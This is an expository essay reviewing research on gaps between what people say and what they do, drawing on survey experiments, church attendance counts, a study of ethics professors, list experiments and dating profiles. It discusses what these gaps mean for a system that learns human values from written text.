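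The third method is to tell respondents, truthfully, that their answers may influence a decision. It reduced the bias by 95% in the same analysis. *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) sets out the conditions under which economists expect honest answers: respondents vote yes or no on a policy at a stated cost, they believe the result matters, and everyone has to pay if the policy goes ahead. Suppose a plan to protect a forest would cost each household $30 in tax. Someone who values the forest at $50 does best to vote yes, and someone who values it at $10 does best to vote no, so neither can gain by lying. If the payment were voluntary, the second person could say yes to encourage the project and then not contribute.

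Even honest votes give little information, because each one shows only whether a person's value is above or below a single price. In the 120 sets of survey votes that Whitehead and colleagues examined, an average of about 23% of respondents still voted yes at the highest price, so nobody knows how much more they would have paid. In 22% of the comparisons between prices, support was higher at the higher price, probably often because the samples were small.

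These remedies seem to have improved the surveys overall. Atozou and colleagues found a median ratio of 1.08 for answers collected or adjusted with such a remedy and 1.58 for the rest. Researchers did not assign the remedies to studies at random, so other improvements in the same studies may explain part of the difference.

### Surveys checked against real votes

Public votes allow a tougher test than laboratory experiments because the stakes are real and were not arranged for research. In *Is hypothetical bias universal?*, Robert Johnston (2006) compared a survey about a public water supply in a Rhode Island village with the binding referendum that followed, and found no significant hypothetical bias. Although the study covers only one village and one proposal, its result fits the theory that people answer honestly when their answers could have consequences, since the respondents knew the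 service and had a real decision ahead of them.

*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared many more decisions. Some Swiss municipalities used to decide by referendum whether to grant citizenship to individual foreign residents. Before each vote, voters received a short official description of the applicant, including country of origin and education. The researchers estimated how much each characteristic had raised or lowered an applicant's support. They then asked a sample of the Swiss population which invented applicants with the same characteristics they would accept.

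The most accurate version of the survey showed two applicants side by side. Its estimates of how much each characteristic mattered were, on average, within about two percentage points of the estimates from the real votes. This is strong evidence that unpaid answers can reveal what people weigh in a decision, even on a subject where many would want to appear fair-minded. The survey also copied the real decision unusually closely, including the facts that voters were given. Other versions, which described the applicants differently or one at a time, were less accurate.

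### Bias in effects

The Swiss study compared the effects of characteristics and not the overall level of support. Fitzgerald argues that researchers should keep these two things apart, and that the usual measure of hypothetical bias covers only the level. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much more people will pay for yogurt with a sustainability label. Let Y be the amount, D = 1 if the yogurt has the label, and S = 1 if the payment is hypothetical. Then

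Y = α + β₁D + β₂S + β₃(D × S)

Here β₁ is the label's effect when people pay, and β₁ + β₃ is its effect when the choice is hypothetical, so β₃ is the bias in the label's effect. The usual measure of hypothetical bias is the average difference between hypothetical and paid amounts, which equals β₂ plus β₃ times the share of people who saw the label.

A survey can measure the price people would pay for a product accurately but still misjudge the value of one of its features. Suppose, with invented prices, that people really pay $2.00 for a plain pot and $2.20 for a labelled one, but in a survey they say $2.00 and $3.00. An experimenter who tested only the plain pot would find no hypothetical bias (β₂ = 0), even though the survey put the label's value at $1.00 instead of $0.20 (β₃ = 0.80). If people instead added a dollar to both real prices, the survey would overstate both prices but still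 give the correct value for the label.

Fitzgerald looked for this in existing data, including an experiment in which 348 people divided five euros between themselves and a stranger. People gave away about 9 percentage points more of the money when it was imaginary. The experimenters also varied whether the money started in the participant's own envelope or in the stranger's. The effect of starting with the money was about 9.5 points lower with imaginary money than with real money, so the bias in the effect was in the opposite direction to the bias in the amount given. The standard error was about 5 points, so this could still be chance. In the yogurt experiment, the corresponding difference in the effect of virtual reality was 5 points, with a standard error of 8. The algebra doesn't depend on these results, but the experiments are too small to show how often the problem is serious.

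Fitzgerald's most striking case comes from a vaccination study by Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2024). An incentive based on donations lowered the number of people who said they would get vaccinated but raised the number who did, even though people who said they wanted the vaccine were much more likely to get it. A health department that relied on the survey would have dropped a policy that increased vaccination.

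Such reversals seem to be uncommon. *Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025) reports 20 experiments with 16,114 participants, based on five field studies of attempts to change people's behavior. Each field study was turned into four kinds of imaginary scenario. The participants' answers nearly always showed an effect in the same direction as the real one, but the estimates of its size varied widely. The paper describes them as too unreliable for weighing a policy's costs against its benefits.

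A value learner depends heavily on effects of this kind because people reveal their values in trade-offs, such as how much more they will pay for a greener product or how heavily they weigh cruelty against a lower price. The journal version of the paper (Fitzgerald, 2026) extends the argument to differences between groups. If hypothetical questions affect doctors and students differently, researchers using a survey can misjudge which group is more cautious, even if the survey is accurate for people on average.

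### From survey answers to ordinary text

Someone who writes a post calling for the rainforest to be saved gives up almost nothing by doing so, just like someone answering a survey. The experiments therefore give some reason to expect people to overstate in text what they would give up for the things they praise. They don't show by how much, because a post like this doesn't include a sum that could be divided by 1.4. Even if it did, the ratios vary so much between studies that a single correction would be wrong for most of them.

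The good results are also hard to transfer to text people write unprompted. In the Swiss survey, everyone judged the same kinds of applicants on the same facts, whether or not they cared about immigration. People who choose to write about immigration often do so because they feel strongly about it, and they mention the facts that suit their case. Counting how often they mention an applicant's education would therefore not show how much education matters to voters. A value learner that can question people could copy the survey's design, and would probably learn more from a few hundred well-chosen pairs than from a great many posts.

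One of the remedies, a warning, can't be applied to text that already exists. But writers sometimes show how certain they are, and "I'd probably donate" may deserve less weight than "I've set up a monthly payment". A developer would have to calibrate such phrases against what the same writers later did, as economists did with survey answers.

The third remedy is more promising, because some writing does affect decisions. A will disposes of the writer's property, and a letter to a planning office may affect what gets built next door. A learner could reasonably give such documents more weight than a forum post on the same subject. It would still have to allow for strategic exaggeration, since a neighbor who wants to stop a building has good reason to overstate the harm. The conditions that Whitehead and colleagues describe rule this out by giving each person one vote at a fixed cost, whereas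 a letter writer can claim any amount of harm for only the cost of postage.

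## Self-reports checked against records of behaviour

A person who writes "I've set up a monthly payment" is reporting a choice, but the payment may not exist. Anyone training a value learner on such reports needs to know how accurate they are. Researchers can check them when someone else has kept a record of the behaviour, such as a membership list, a head count or a phone's location history.

### LaPiere's hotels and restaurants

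The sociologist Richard LaPiere made the most famous comparison of words with conduct. In the early 1930s, when prejudice against Asians was common in the United States, he toured the country with a Chinese couple. Only one of the 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places they visited turned them away, though LaPiere had expected many refusals. Six months later he wrote to the same places to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92%) said no.

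These results, which LaPiere published in 1934, are weaker evidence that attitudes don't predict behavior than people often claim when they cite them as proof. A clerk may have admitted the couple while the owner answered the letter. The clerk also faced two particular guests travelling with a white professor, whereas the letter asked about a whole race. Refusing guests at the desk requires a confrontation, which refusing by post avoids. About half the establishments never replied to the letter.

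The owners also sounded more prejudiced in their written replies than their staff were in person. Social desirability bias may explain this, because many white Americans in the 1930s thought it respectable to exclude Chinese guests, and "no" could have been the answer that looked good. A modern reader would expect the bias to have the opposite effect, so anyone correcting old texts for it would have to know which answers were flattering at the time.

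Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that most people misread the study. LaPiere used "attitude" to mean a tendency to act in a certain way, so he saw the discrepancy as one between people's real attitudes and what a questionnaire measures. On that reading, he was warning researchers about questionnaires, and the hotel owners were not necessarily hypocrites.

### Church attendance

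Church attendance allows a closer comparison, because the claim and the record concern the same act. For years, more than 40% of Americans told the polling company Gallup that they had attended church in the past seven days. In 1993, the sociologists Kirk Hadaway, Penny Long Marler and Mark Chaves published a test of that figure based on counts at Protestant churches in Ashtabula County, Ohio, and Catholic churches in 18 dioceses. In Religion Online's *Did You Really Go To Church This Week?*, Hadaway and Marler report that the counts put attendance at 20% for Protestants and 28% for Catholics, while polls suggested 40% and 50%.

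To avoid missing anyone, the researchers drove through the county to locate every church, according to a summary by the Freedom From Religion Foundation, *New survey reveals polling bias*. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Researchers Challenge Data on Churchgoing* that they counted people in pews and cars in car parks, and collected attendance reports from pastors. Each method has its own errors, since a parked car doesn't show how many people came in it and a pastor may round up.

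In Christianity Today (2006), the sociologist Robert Woodberry objected to treating head counts as the gold standard for judging polls, because nobody knows how accurate the counts are. He noted that the better face-to-face surveys put attendance between 30% and 40%. Another researcher quoted in the article guessed that the true figure was 27% to 30%, though 20% would not have surprised him much.

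Phone location data can record attendance without relying on memory or on pastors. In *Religious Worship Attendance in America*, Pope (2024) used data from about 2.1 million phones between April 2019 and February 2020. He counted visits only on a religion's main day of worship, such as Sunday for most churches, to avoid counting parents dropping children at a church preschool as worshippers. He called someone a weekly attender if their phone was at a place of worship in at least 36 of the 47 weeks.

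| Attendance | Share who claim it in surveys | Share found in phone data |
|---|---|---|
| At least once a year | 46% | 73% |
| At least once a month | 30% | 21% |
| Weekly | 22% | 5% |

In the first row, the phone figure is higher than the survey figure because the survey told people to leave out weddings and funerals, which the phone data can't separate from services. Even when Pope counted visits on any day of the week, the share of weekly attenders in the last row rose only to 9%, which he considers almost certainly too high.

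Pope checked the phone data against crowds of known size. The data gave an average attendance of 30,364 at a sample of baseball games, against a true average of 30,313, but undercounted basketball crowds by about 30%. In a separate survey, 87% of worshippers said they always or almost always take their phone to services. Orthodox Jews, who don't use phones on the Sabbath, barely appear in the data. The company's map listed only about 229,000 of the country's roughly 380,000 places of worship, so Pope had to scale up his results.

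Missed visits matter most for the weekly figure, because it depends on a cut-off of 36 recorded visits. Among people who attend in 42 of the 47 weeks, nearly half will fall below the cut-off if the data miss 15% of visits at random, and almost all will if the data miss 30%. The share of weekly attenders stayed at 5% when Pope kept only the most closely tracked phones, so gaps in tracking are probably not the main problem. That check does not account for phones left at home or churches missing from the map. The demographer Lyman Stone has criticized the use of phone data here, and Pope defended it in *Response from Devin Pope, on religious attendance* (2024).

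Attendance in an average week is a more reliable measure because it doesn't depend on a cut-off. Taken literally, the survey answers imply about 24%, counting the 22% who go every week and about a quarter of the 8% who go monthly. Pope's phone data imply about 45 million people, or 14% of the population. The American Time Use Survey, whose interviewers ask people to go through everything they did the day before without singling out religion, falls between the two, with 19% at worship on a typical Sunday in 2019. So people seem to overstate their attendance by a factor of perhaps 1.3 to 1.7, rather than the factor of four suggested by the figures for people who go every week.

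Lohr (2025), in *How Many People Attend Religious Services?*, reports that the 2020 US Religion Census identified 161 million adherents in 356,739 congregations. Congregations' own statistics like these don't establish how many people attend services, because an adherent need not attend.

Some sociologists think many survey respondents answer a slightly different question from the one they were asked. When asked how often they go to church, they reply as if asked whether they are churchgoing people. If so, a false report of behaviour can still accurately reflect what a person values. From a false claim such as "I go every Sunday", a value learner would get the person's attendance wrong but might correctly infer that religion matters to them.

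### Ethics professors

One might expect ethics professors to match their conduct to their words better than others do. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked respondents how good or bad various acts are, then how they themselves behaved. For three of the acts, they also had direct evidence of behaviour. They published the final version as *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014).

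| Behavior | Stated norm | Self-report | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering students' emails | About 84% call it bad not to | About half claim to answer every one | Of 122 who claimed this, 31% answered all three test emails |
| Belonging to the philosophers' professional society | About two-thirds of philosophers call it good | 78% of philosophers | 68% |
| Voting | 88% call it good | 98% of eligible respondents say they voted in the 2008 presidential election | About 96% did |

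The test emails came from invented students asking about things like office hours. The share of emails that professors said they answered had a correlation of only 0.14 with their actual replies, where 0 means that one measure is no guide to the other and 1 means that each predicts the other perfectly. Professors who thought it bad to ignore students answered 63% of the test emails, and the rest answered 61%. Professors' views on ignoring students correlated more strongly (0.26) with the share of emails they said they answered. Their descriptions of their conduct thus agreed better with their principles than with what they did. However, some respondents later said they had taken "student" to mean a student whose name they knew.

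The results for voting were very different. The professors accurately reported how often they voted, even though Americans in general tend to exaggerate this. Few of the professors had a poor voting record to conceal, because professors vote so reliably.

The groups' stated norms differed most on eating meat. Sixty percent of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. Yet 37% of ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of other philosophers and 45% of professors in other fields. The gap between stated views and reported behaviour was wider among the women in philosophy born in 1960 or later, though there were only 27 of them. In this group, 81% rated eating meat as morally bad, but 38% reported eating it at their last dinner, nearly the same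 rate as everyone else.

People's stated opinions still predicted their own behaviour somewhat. Schwitzgebel and Rust found that, across all the groups, 27% of those who called eating meat bad had eaten it the evening before, compared with 47% of those who didn't call it bad. But the difference in opinion between the professions greatly exaggerated the difference in what they ate. A value learner that used moral philosophers' writing to predict their diet would exaggerate that difference too. The same writing might be the right evidence for learning what careful people conclude about eating animals.

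Ethicists also set higher standards for charity. Only 9% of them thought that a typical professor didn't need to give anything, compared with about 25% in the other groups. But the correlation between how much respondents thought a professor should give and how much they said they gave was weakest among ethicists (0.33) and strongest among non-philosophers (0.62). Both correlations are between things respondents said. The only direct test was an offer to give $10 to charity for each completed survey, and 59% of ethicists responded whether or not they received the offer.

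### Values and everyday behavior

Schwitzgebel and Rust asked about particular acts. The values in Schwartz's scheme, such as tradition or benevolence, are much broader, so one might expect them to predict conduct less well. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, compared the importance people gave to each of the ten values with how often they did things that express it. The strength of the relation varied a good deal:

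- Strong: stimulation and tradition.
- Moderate: hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction.
- Marginal: security, conformity, achievement and benevolence.

Bardi and Schwartz suggest that norms explain part of this pattern. Nearly everyone is expected to help a sick relative, so even people who care little about benevolence do it, and the act reveals little about their values. People who go skydiving probably like excitement, because nobody has to go. If this is right, behavior is least informative about the values that a society enforces most, and the same is probably true of public statements.

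Some relations between values and behavior are stronger than most findings in this field. *Do 'good values' lead to 'good' health-behaviours?* reports correlations above 0.62 for tradition and for hedonism and stimulation, each compared with a set of matching behaviors. The participants were undergraduates who reported their own behavior, so a student who wanted to seem traditional could have exaggerated both the value and the behavior. But the relation remained strong when partners or peers rated the behavior instead. Partners see a great deal, but their ratings may partly reflect what the person says.

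*Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) discusses value-ambivalent behavior, which some people do because of one value and others because of its opposite. One man may volunteer at a shelter out of concern for the homeless and another to impress an employer. The two motives can cancel out in a correlation, and a researcher would then wrongly conclude that values have nothing to do with volunteering.

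To study the motives behind everyday behaviour, Skimina and colleagues contacted 374 people seven times a day for a week. They asked what each person had been doing in the past 15 minutes and how important various values had been to them while doing it. Participants reported 9,416 acts, all recent enough that they had little time to forget them. The values they reported fitted the activities in meaningful ways, but both the values and the activities were self-reported.

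### Intentions and later conduct

Intentions are much more specific than values, and psychologists have often compared them with what people later do. In 2002 Paschal Sheeran combined ten earlier meta-analyses, covering 422 studies, and found an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and behavior. Intentions therefore accounted for 28% of the variation in behavior (0.53 squared), which is a strong relation by the standards of psychology. However, many of the studies relied on people's own reports of what they had done.

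"I'm not going to take up running" predicts behaviour better than "I'm going to take up running", because the gap between intention and behaviour comes mostly from people who intend to act and don't. Sheeran found that people who don't intend to do something rarely do it, whereas about half of those who intend to act don't. A 2023 meta-analysis of physical activity by Feil, Fritsch and Rhodes found much the same, with 48% of those who intended to exercise not doing so.

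These correlations don't prove that intentions cause behavior, since an existing habit could produce both. Thomas Webb and Sheeran addressed this in 2006 by pooling 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions. On average, the experiments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behavior by 0.36. Changing people's intentions therefore does change their behavior, but by roughly half as much.

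### Comparing an attitude with many acts

The psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein thought that many of the disappointing results came from comparing a general attitude with a single act. A general attitude, such as being religious, covers thousands of possible acts, and whether someone does any one of them also depends on the weather, their health and their other plans that day. They argued that researchers should compare a general attitude with a broad sample of acts, and use a specific attitude to predict a specific act.

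The arithmetic supports them. Suppose an attitude has a correlation of r with each of n acts, and each pair of acts has a correlation of ρ. The correlation between the attitude and the total number of acts a person performs is then

R = r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With r = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, the attitude is a poor guide to any single act but a fairly good guide to the total:

| Number of acts | Correlation between attitude and total |
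|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.61 |

The attitudes are the same in every row. Accidents that affect only one act, such as a cold on the day of the service, cancel out in the total, while the attitude's influence accumulates. The correlation can't rise above r/√ρ, which is 0.63 here, because some influences affect all the acts alike.

Real data show this pattern. In 1974 Fishbein and Ajzen asked students about their attitude to religion and which of 100 religious acts they had performed. Attitude had an average correlation of about 0.14 with single acts, but its correlation with the total was above 0.6. Those students reported their own acts, whereas two years later Russell Weigel and Lee Newman observed what residents of a New England town did when given the chance to sign petitions, pick up litter and recycle. The residents' environmental attitudes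 had an average correlation of 0.29 with single acts and a correlation of 0.62 with an index of all 14.

The reply works well against LaPiere, who compared a general question about a race with a single decision at a reception desk. It works less well against the email study, where the stated norm closely matched the act being measured but still predicted almost none of it. Ajzen and Fishbein could respond that thinking it bad to ignore students' emails is different from intending to answer them.

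A high correlation between self-reports and behaviour also leaves room for large errors, because it shows that people who claim more tend to do more, not that their claims are accurate. If everyone reported twice as many church visits as they made, reported and actual visits would still correlate perfectly. A value learner could therefore rank people correctly by devotion or generosity from what they write, yet badly misjudge how much any of them would give up for their faith or for other people.

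### Telling the causes apart

The pattern of errors can help to show why people's claims don't match the records. Honest forgetting should produce mistakes in both directions, while misreporting should favor the speaker. Among philosophers missing from the professional society's list, 44% of the ethicists and 39% of the others said they were members. Only 6% of respondents made the opposite mistake. That looks like misreporting, although a few people may have forgotten to renew. The errors about voting look more like forgetting. Professors with complete voting records remembered voting in an average of 9.2 elections since 2000 but had voted in 10.6, and the ones they missed may well have been minor local contests.

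Schwitzgebel and Rust also checked the self-reports within their survey by asking about a habit and then about the most recent occasion, which is harder to misreport in one's own favor. Of the respondents who said they ate meat at one meal a week, 21% said they had eaten it the evening before, when at most 14%, or one in seven, should have. Reports of how often people spoke to their mothers showed no such bias. The same professors seem to have flattered themselves about some things and not others, so a single correction for each writer would not work.

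A record of behaviour can't show whether the writer knows that a claim is false. Gallup acknowledges that faulty memory and a perhaps unconscious effort to live up to an idealized standard may affect its own attendance figures. Such an unconscious effort is closer to self-deception than to lying, but a head count would be the same in either case.

Weak will and lack of opportunity are hard to tell apart in records of behaviour. A woman who meant to exercise but stayed on the sofa leaves the same record as one who meant to exercise but whose child fell ill. Webb and Sheeran found that stronger intentions changed behaviour less when people had little control over the act or when the act easily becomes a habit. This suggests that both circumstances and habit keep people from doing what they intend.

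Blood donation shows how much behaviour can depend on opportunity. Among the ethicists, 84% rated giving blood regularly as good, but only 8% said they gave at least once a year. However, 38% said they were not eligible to give blood. If they were telling the truth, their not donating is not evidence of what they value.

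## How an audience changes what people say and write

Head counts at churches can't show whether people are lying or deceiving themselves about their attendance. Changing the audience can help, because a lie can't make someone look good if nobody knows who told it.

The psychologist Delroy Paulhus divided social desirability bias into two parts, in work that Paulhus Lab's *Socially Desirable Responding* traces back to 1984. **Impression management** is a deliberate attempt to look good to other people. In self-deception, the person believes the flattering answer. Suppose v is how much someone really cares about charity, on some scale, and y is how much they say they care. Then

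y = v + s + a·m

Here s is how far the person has deceived themselves, and m is what they would add to impress people who know who they are. The factor a runs from 0, when nobody can identify the speaker, to 1, when everyone can. Anonymity removes the last term but leaves s, so comparing identified with anonymous answers measures m but not s.

*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) adds a third motive, fear of material harm. Someone with undeclared earnings may lie to an interviewer to avoid prosecution, even if they don't care what the interviewer thinks of them. Anonymity should remove this motive too, as long as the person trusts it.

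The division may be less clear in practice. *Substance and style in socially desirable responding* describes two groups of army officer trainees (57 and 62 people) who answered questionnaires about themselves as applicants and again three years later. They generally gave more flattering answers as applicants. This fits poorly with the theory, because one of the scales was designed to measure self-deception, which shouldn't depend on who is reading. The trainees also ranked in much the same order both times, so the scales partly measure lasting differences between people.

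### Hiding an answer in a list

A list experiment lets people admit to something without the researcher knowing which of them did. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) explains the method with a survey of Kenyans about vote buying in the 2007 elections. Interviewers read a control group four things that might have happened to them during the campaign, such as seeing posters or discussing it with a chief, and asked only how many had happened. A second group heard a fifth item, receiving money from a party or politician. A third group's fifth item was voting for a party or politician because of such money.

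| People who answered | 1 item | 2 items | 3 items | 4 items | 5 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 290 | 235 | 72 | 25 | – |
| Group asked about receiving money | 235 | 280 | 96 | 30 | 12 |
| Group asked about being influenced | 215 | 204 | 113 | 29 | 8 |

The control group reported an average of 1.73 items, and the other two groups reported 1.93 and 1.96. Each person heard a randomly chosen list, so the higher averages must come from the fifth item. About 20% of people had received money (1.93 − 1.73), and about 23% had let money decide their vote (1.96 − 1.73).

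The share of people influenced by the money can't really be larger than the share who received it, but each estimate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. When interviewers asked directly, the share who admitted receiving money was roughly the same as the list estimate, but clearly fewer people admitted that it had influenced their vote. Respondents seem to have been willing to report the bribe but ashamed of having acted on it.

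The secrecy makes the estimate much less precise, because only some of the respondents hear the sensitive item and their answers to the other items add noise. In a typical case with 2,000 respondents, Blair and his co-authors put the standard error at 1.1 points for a direct question and 4.1 for a list. The list would need about 28,000 respondents to be as precise as the direct question. With 1,000 respondents, a direct question gets closer to the truth on average unless its bias exceeds about 5.5 points.

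Blair and colleagues also compared direct questions with lists across 264 experiments. In the table below, a positive number means that people claimed something more often when asked directly.

| Topic | Expected distortion | Average difference (points) | 95% interval | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Overstated | +14 | +7 to +21 | 21 |
| Criticism of authoritarian regimes | Understated | −8 | −16 to 0 | 13 |
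| Vote buying | Understated | −8 | −13 to −4 | 19 |
| Voting | Overstated | +7 | −1 to +14 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Understated | +4 | −2 to +9 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Understated | −1 | −7 to +4 | 12 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Understated | −1 | −8 to +6 | 16 |

The difference is largest for support for authoritarian regimes, where an honest answer could bring punishment as well as disapproval. The results for prejudice surprised Blair and his co-authors, who had expected people to hide it. Perhaps prejudiced people answer honestly, or perhaps the list doesn't make them feel safe. They also may not think of themselves as prejudiced, in which case secrecy wouldn't change their answers.

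A list experiment can give a higher figure than a direct question and still be less accurate. *The Social Desirability Atlas* found only two studies that checked list experiments against records for each respondent, and in both the list was less accurate than a direct question. In one, on tax evasion by firms in Uganda, 85% of the firms that had evaded tax denied it when asked directly. But about 18% of the reports of evasion from the list were false, compared with 5% from direct questions, probably because the task confused people. In the other, on voting, some respondents seem to have given any plausible number without counting.

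Elaborate promises of secrecy can also make people suspicious. In the randomized response technique, respondents toss a coin in private, then answer truthfully if it lands heads and say yes if it lands tails. If 20 out of 100 people say no, then about 30 of the roughly 50 who got heads said yes, which suggests that about 60% have done what the question describes. In one set of experiments, more than 79% of participants said they fully understood such instructions, but fewer than 23% trusted the method to keep them anonymous.

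### Fake lie detectors and absent interviewers

The bogus pipeline uses fear of exposure, rather than secrecy, to get honest answers. An experimenter connects participants to an impressive machine and tells them that it can detect their real attitudes. The machine detects nothing, but participants who believe it works would rather admit to an unflattering view than be caught hiding it. Psychologists who pooled 31 studies found that the procedure reliably made answers less flattering, and that it worked better when participants had to guess what the machine would show. The procedure should have no effect on self-deception, because someone who believes the flattering answer expects the machine to confirm it.

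Removing the interviewer is simpler and needs no deception. During Norway's 2019 local elections, according to the *Atlas*, researchers randomly assigned people to a phone or web survey and compared their answers with official records. On the phone, 4.2% claimed to have voted when they hadn't, compared with 2.8% on the web. The interviewer's presence accounts for the difference of about 1.4 points, which is an estimate of one part of m. Forgetting probably explains little of the overreporting that remained on the web, since only 0.3% made the opposite mistake in either survey. Self-deception might explain it, or awareness that researchers could link the answers to a name.

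Sometimes removing the audience makes no measurable difference. The *Atlas* cites an experiment in which hiding people's identities from the experimenters had no significant effect on how they played games about sharing and trust.

### Views that people keep to themselves

The economist Timur Kuran studied what happens when people across a whole society adjust what they say to their audience. As quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, he defines a private preference as what a person would express without social pressure, and a public preference as what they convey to others. He uses **preference falsification** to mean choosing a public preference that differs from the private one.

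Kuran thinks revolutions often take people by surprise because opponents of a government are afraid to speak out until enough others have. In an interview with Persuasion, he mentions that Lenin told an audience a few weeks before the February Revolution of 1917 that he would never see the great revolution. Imagine ten people who all privately oppose their government. The first will say so even if nobody else does. The second and third will each speak once two others have, the fourth once three have, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Only the first person speaks, so the government looks secure. If the second person becomes slightly braver and needs only one other, she speaks too, which is enough for the third, then the fourth, until all ten are protesting.

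A value learner trained on what these people wrote might treat the jump in opposition from 10% to 100% as a change in their values, even though their private views stayed the same.

People can also hide a majority view because they each believe they are in the minority. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) tested for it among 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. The men came in groups of about 30 from the same area and on average knew half of their group. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. But about three-quarters underestimated how many others in their group had agreed, even though the best guess won a gift card.

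The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. About 32% of the informed men chose the service, compared with 23% of the uninformed men. The increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support. When the researchers phoned three to five months later, about 16% of the informed men said that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the uninformed men. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many wives had such a job.

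The men may have thought that the researchers wanted a liberal answer. To check this, the researchers ran a national survey of about 1,500 men, in which 82% agreed when asked directly. The figure from a list experiment was 80%, so there is little sign that the men were trying to please the researchers. They may not have been lying to their neighbors either, since most said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and the men who discussed it least misjudged the others most. A later survey of students in Riyadh, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely replicated the misperception but found markedly different patterns in answers about how women's work affects the family.

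The case also shows that choices can be misleading evidence of values. In the national survey, only 4% of the men had a wife working outside the home. A value learner that saw only their conduct would probably infer that they opposed it, when part of the reason was a false belief about other men. However, even among the informed men, about two-thirds took the gift card. A man can think that women should be allowed to work outside the home without wanting his own wife to do so.

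### Profiles checked against their owners

People who write dating profiles have reason to exaggerate, and researchers can check some of their claims. *Separating Fact From Fiction* (Toma, Hancock and Ellison, 2008) compared the profiles of 80 online daters in New York with their height and weight, measured in a laboratory, and the age on their driver's license. After allowing for half an inch of rounding in height and five pounds in weight, the study found that 81% had given at least one false figure. About 60% misstated their weight, 48% their height and 19% their age.

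Most of the errors in the dating profiles were too small to notice on a date. On average, profiles were off by 0.8 inches in height, 9 pounds in weight and about half a year in age. Men tended to overstate their height, and women understated their weight by an average of 8.5 pounds. Most of the errors were probably deliberate, because people whose figures were further from the truth also rated their profiles as less accurate. That correlation was strong for age (−0.73) but only −0.30 for weight and −0.22 for height, so some people may not have known what they weighed.

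Toma and her co-authors explain the small lies by two opposing pressures. A dater can take time to edit a profile, and no facial expression gives a lie away. But the profile is a lasting record, and the dater hopes to meet its readers. Participants who had posted a photo, which makes a person recognizable, rated their profiles as slightly more accurate than those who hadn't (4.79 against 4.62 out of 5). An audience can therefore encourage exaggeration, but it can also discourage it when readers know the writer, or soon will, and could notice.

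Research on social networks gives a more favorable picture. *Facebook Profiles Reflect Actual Personality, Not Self-Idealization* (Back, Stopfer and colleagues, 2010) studied young users of Facebook in the United States and of a similar site in Germany. Research assistants who had never met the users guessed their personalities from their profiles. The researchers compared these guesses with measures of each user's actual personality and the personality the user would ideally have. According to Medical Xpress' *Facebook profiles capture true personality* (2009), the guesses were accurate and were not affected by the users' ideals. Observers were most accurate on extraversion and least accurate on neuroticism.

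Back and colleagues measured each American user's actual personality using the user's own answers and reports from four friends. For the German users, they had only the users' own answers to two questionnaires. If a German user had an inflated view of himself, a flattering profile would have matched his inflated answers and counted as accurate. The American result is stronger evidence because the friends' reports could correct for some of this inflation.

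The two studies are more compatible than their titles suggest. Someone who adds half an inch to his height barely changes his place in a ranking by height. In the dating study, a formula based mainly on the profiles explained 96% of the variation in real height, even though nearly half of the people had misstated theirs. Observers of a social-network profile form a general impression from many details, so a few improved ones need not mislead them much. In both studies, at least some readers could also compare the profile with the person.

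Claims about values are harder to check than claims about height. A date will notice within seconds that someone is three inches shorter than they claimed, but might take years to find out that someone who "values honesty above everything" doesn't. People could therefore exaggerate their values much more than their height, though neither study measured this.

### From survey answers to public posts

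According to Blair and his co-authors, sensitive questions distort answers only when four conditions hold: the respondent has a person or group in mind, thinks that audience could learn the answer, believes that audience prefers a particular answer, and expects to suffer for giving a different one. Researchers can weaken the second condition by promising to keep survey answers confidential. The condition is fully met when people post publicly under their own names, because they want others to read what they write.

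The writer of a post also chooses the subject, whereas a survey asks everyone the same question. Suppose that 82% of men support women working outside the home, as in the Saudi survey, but each opponent writes about it ten times as often as each supporter because he thinks most people agree with him. The opponents' share of the posts is then

(0.18 × 10) / (0.18 × 10 + 0.82) ≈ 0.69

A reader would wrongly conclude that most men are opposed, even though every post is sincere. Correcting each post for flattery wouldn't help, because the error comes from supporters not posting.

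Survey respondents usually deal with one interviewer, while a post may reach the writer's friends, mother and employer, who often want to hear different things. Blair and his co-authors point out that people hide racist views in some circles and flaunt them in others, so people can overstate a value on one forum and understate it on another. A writer who wants to offend nobody may stick to values that all the readers share, such as kindness, and leave out the ones that would distinguish him from other people. A value learner would need information about the intended readers to determine even the direction in which to correct a post.

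Posts also leave a lasting record, which, as with dating profiles, should discourage lies that a reader could later expose. But it gives people a reason to leave out unpopular opinions, since a future employer may find them. An archive of posts could therefore contain fewer false statements than conversation does but give a less complete picture of what people value.

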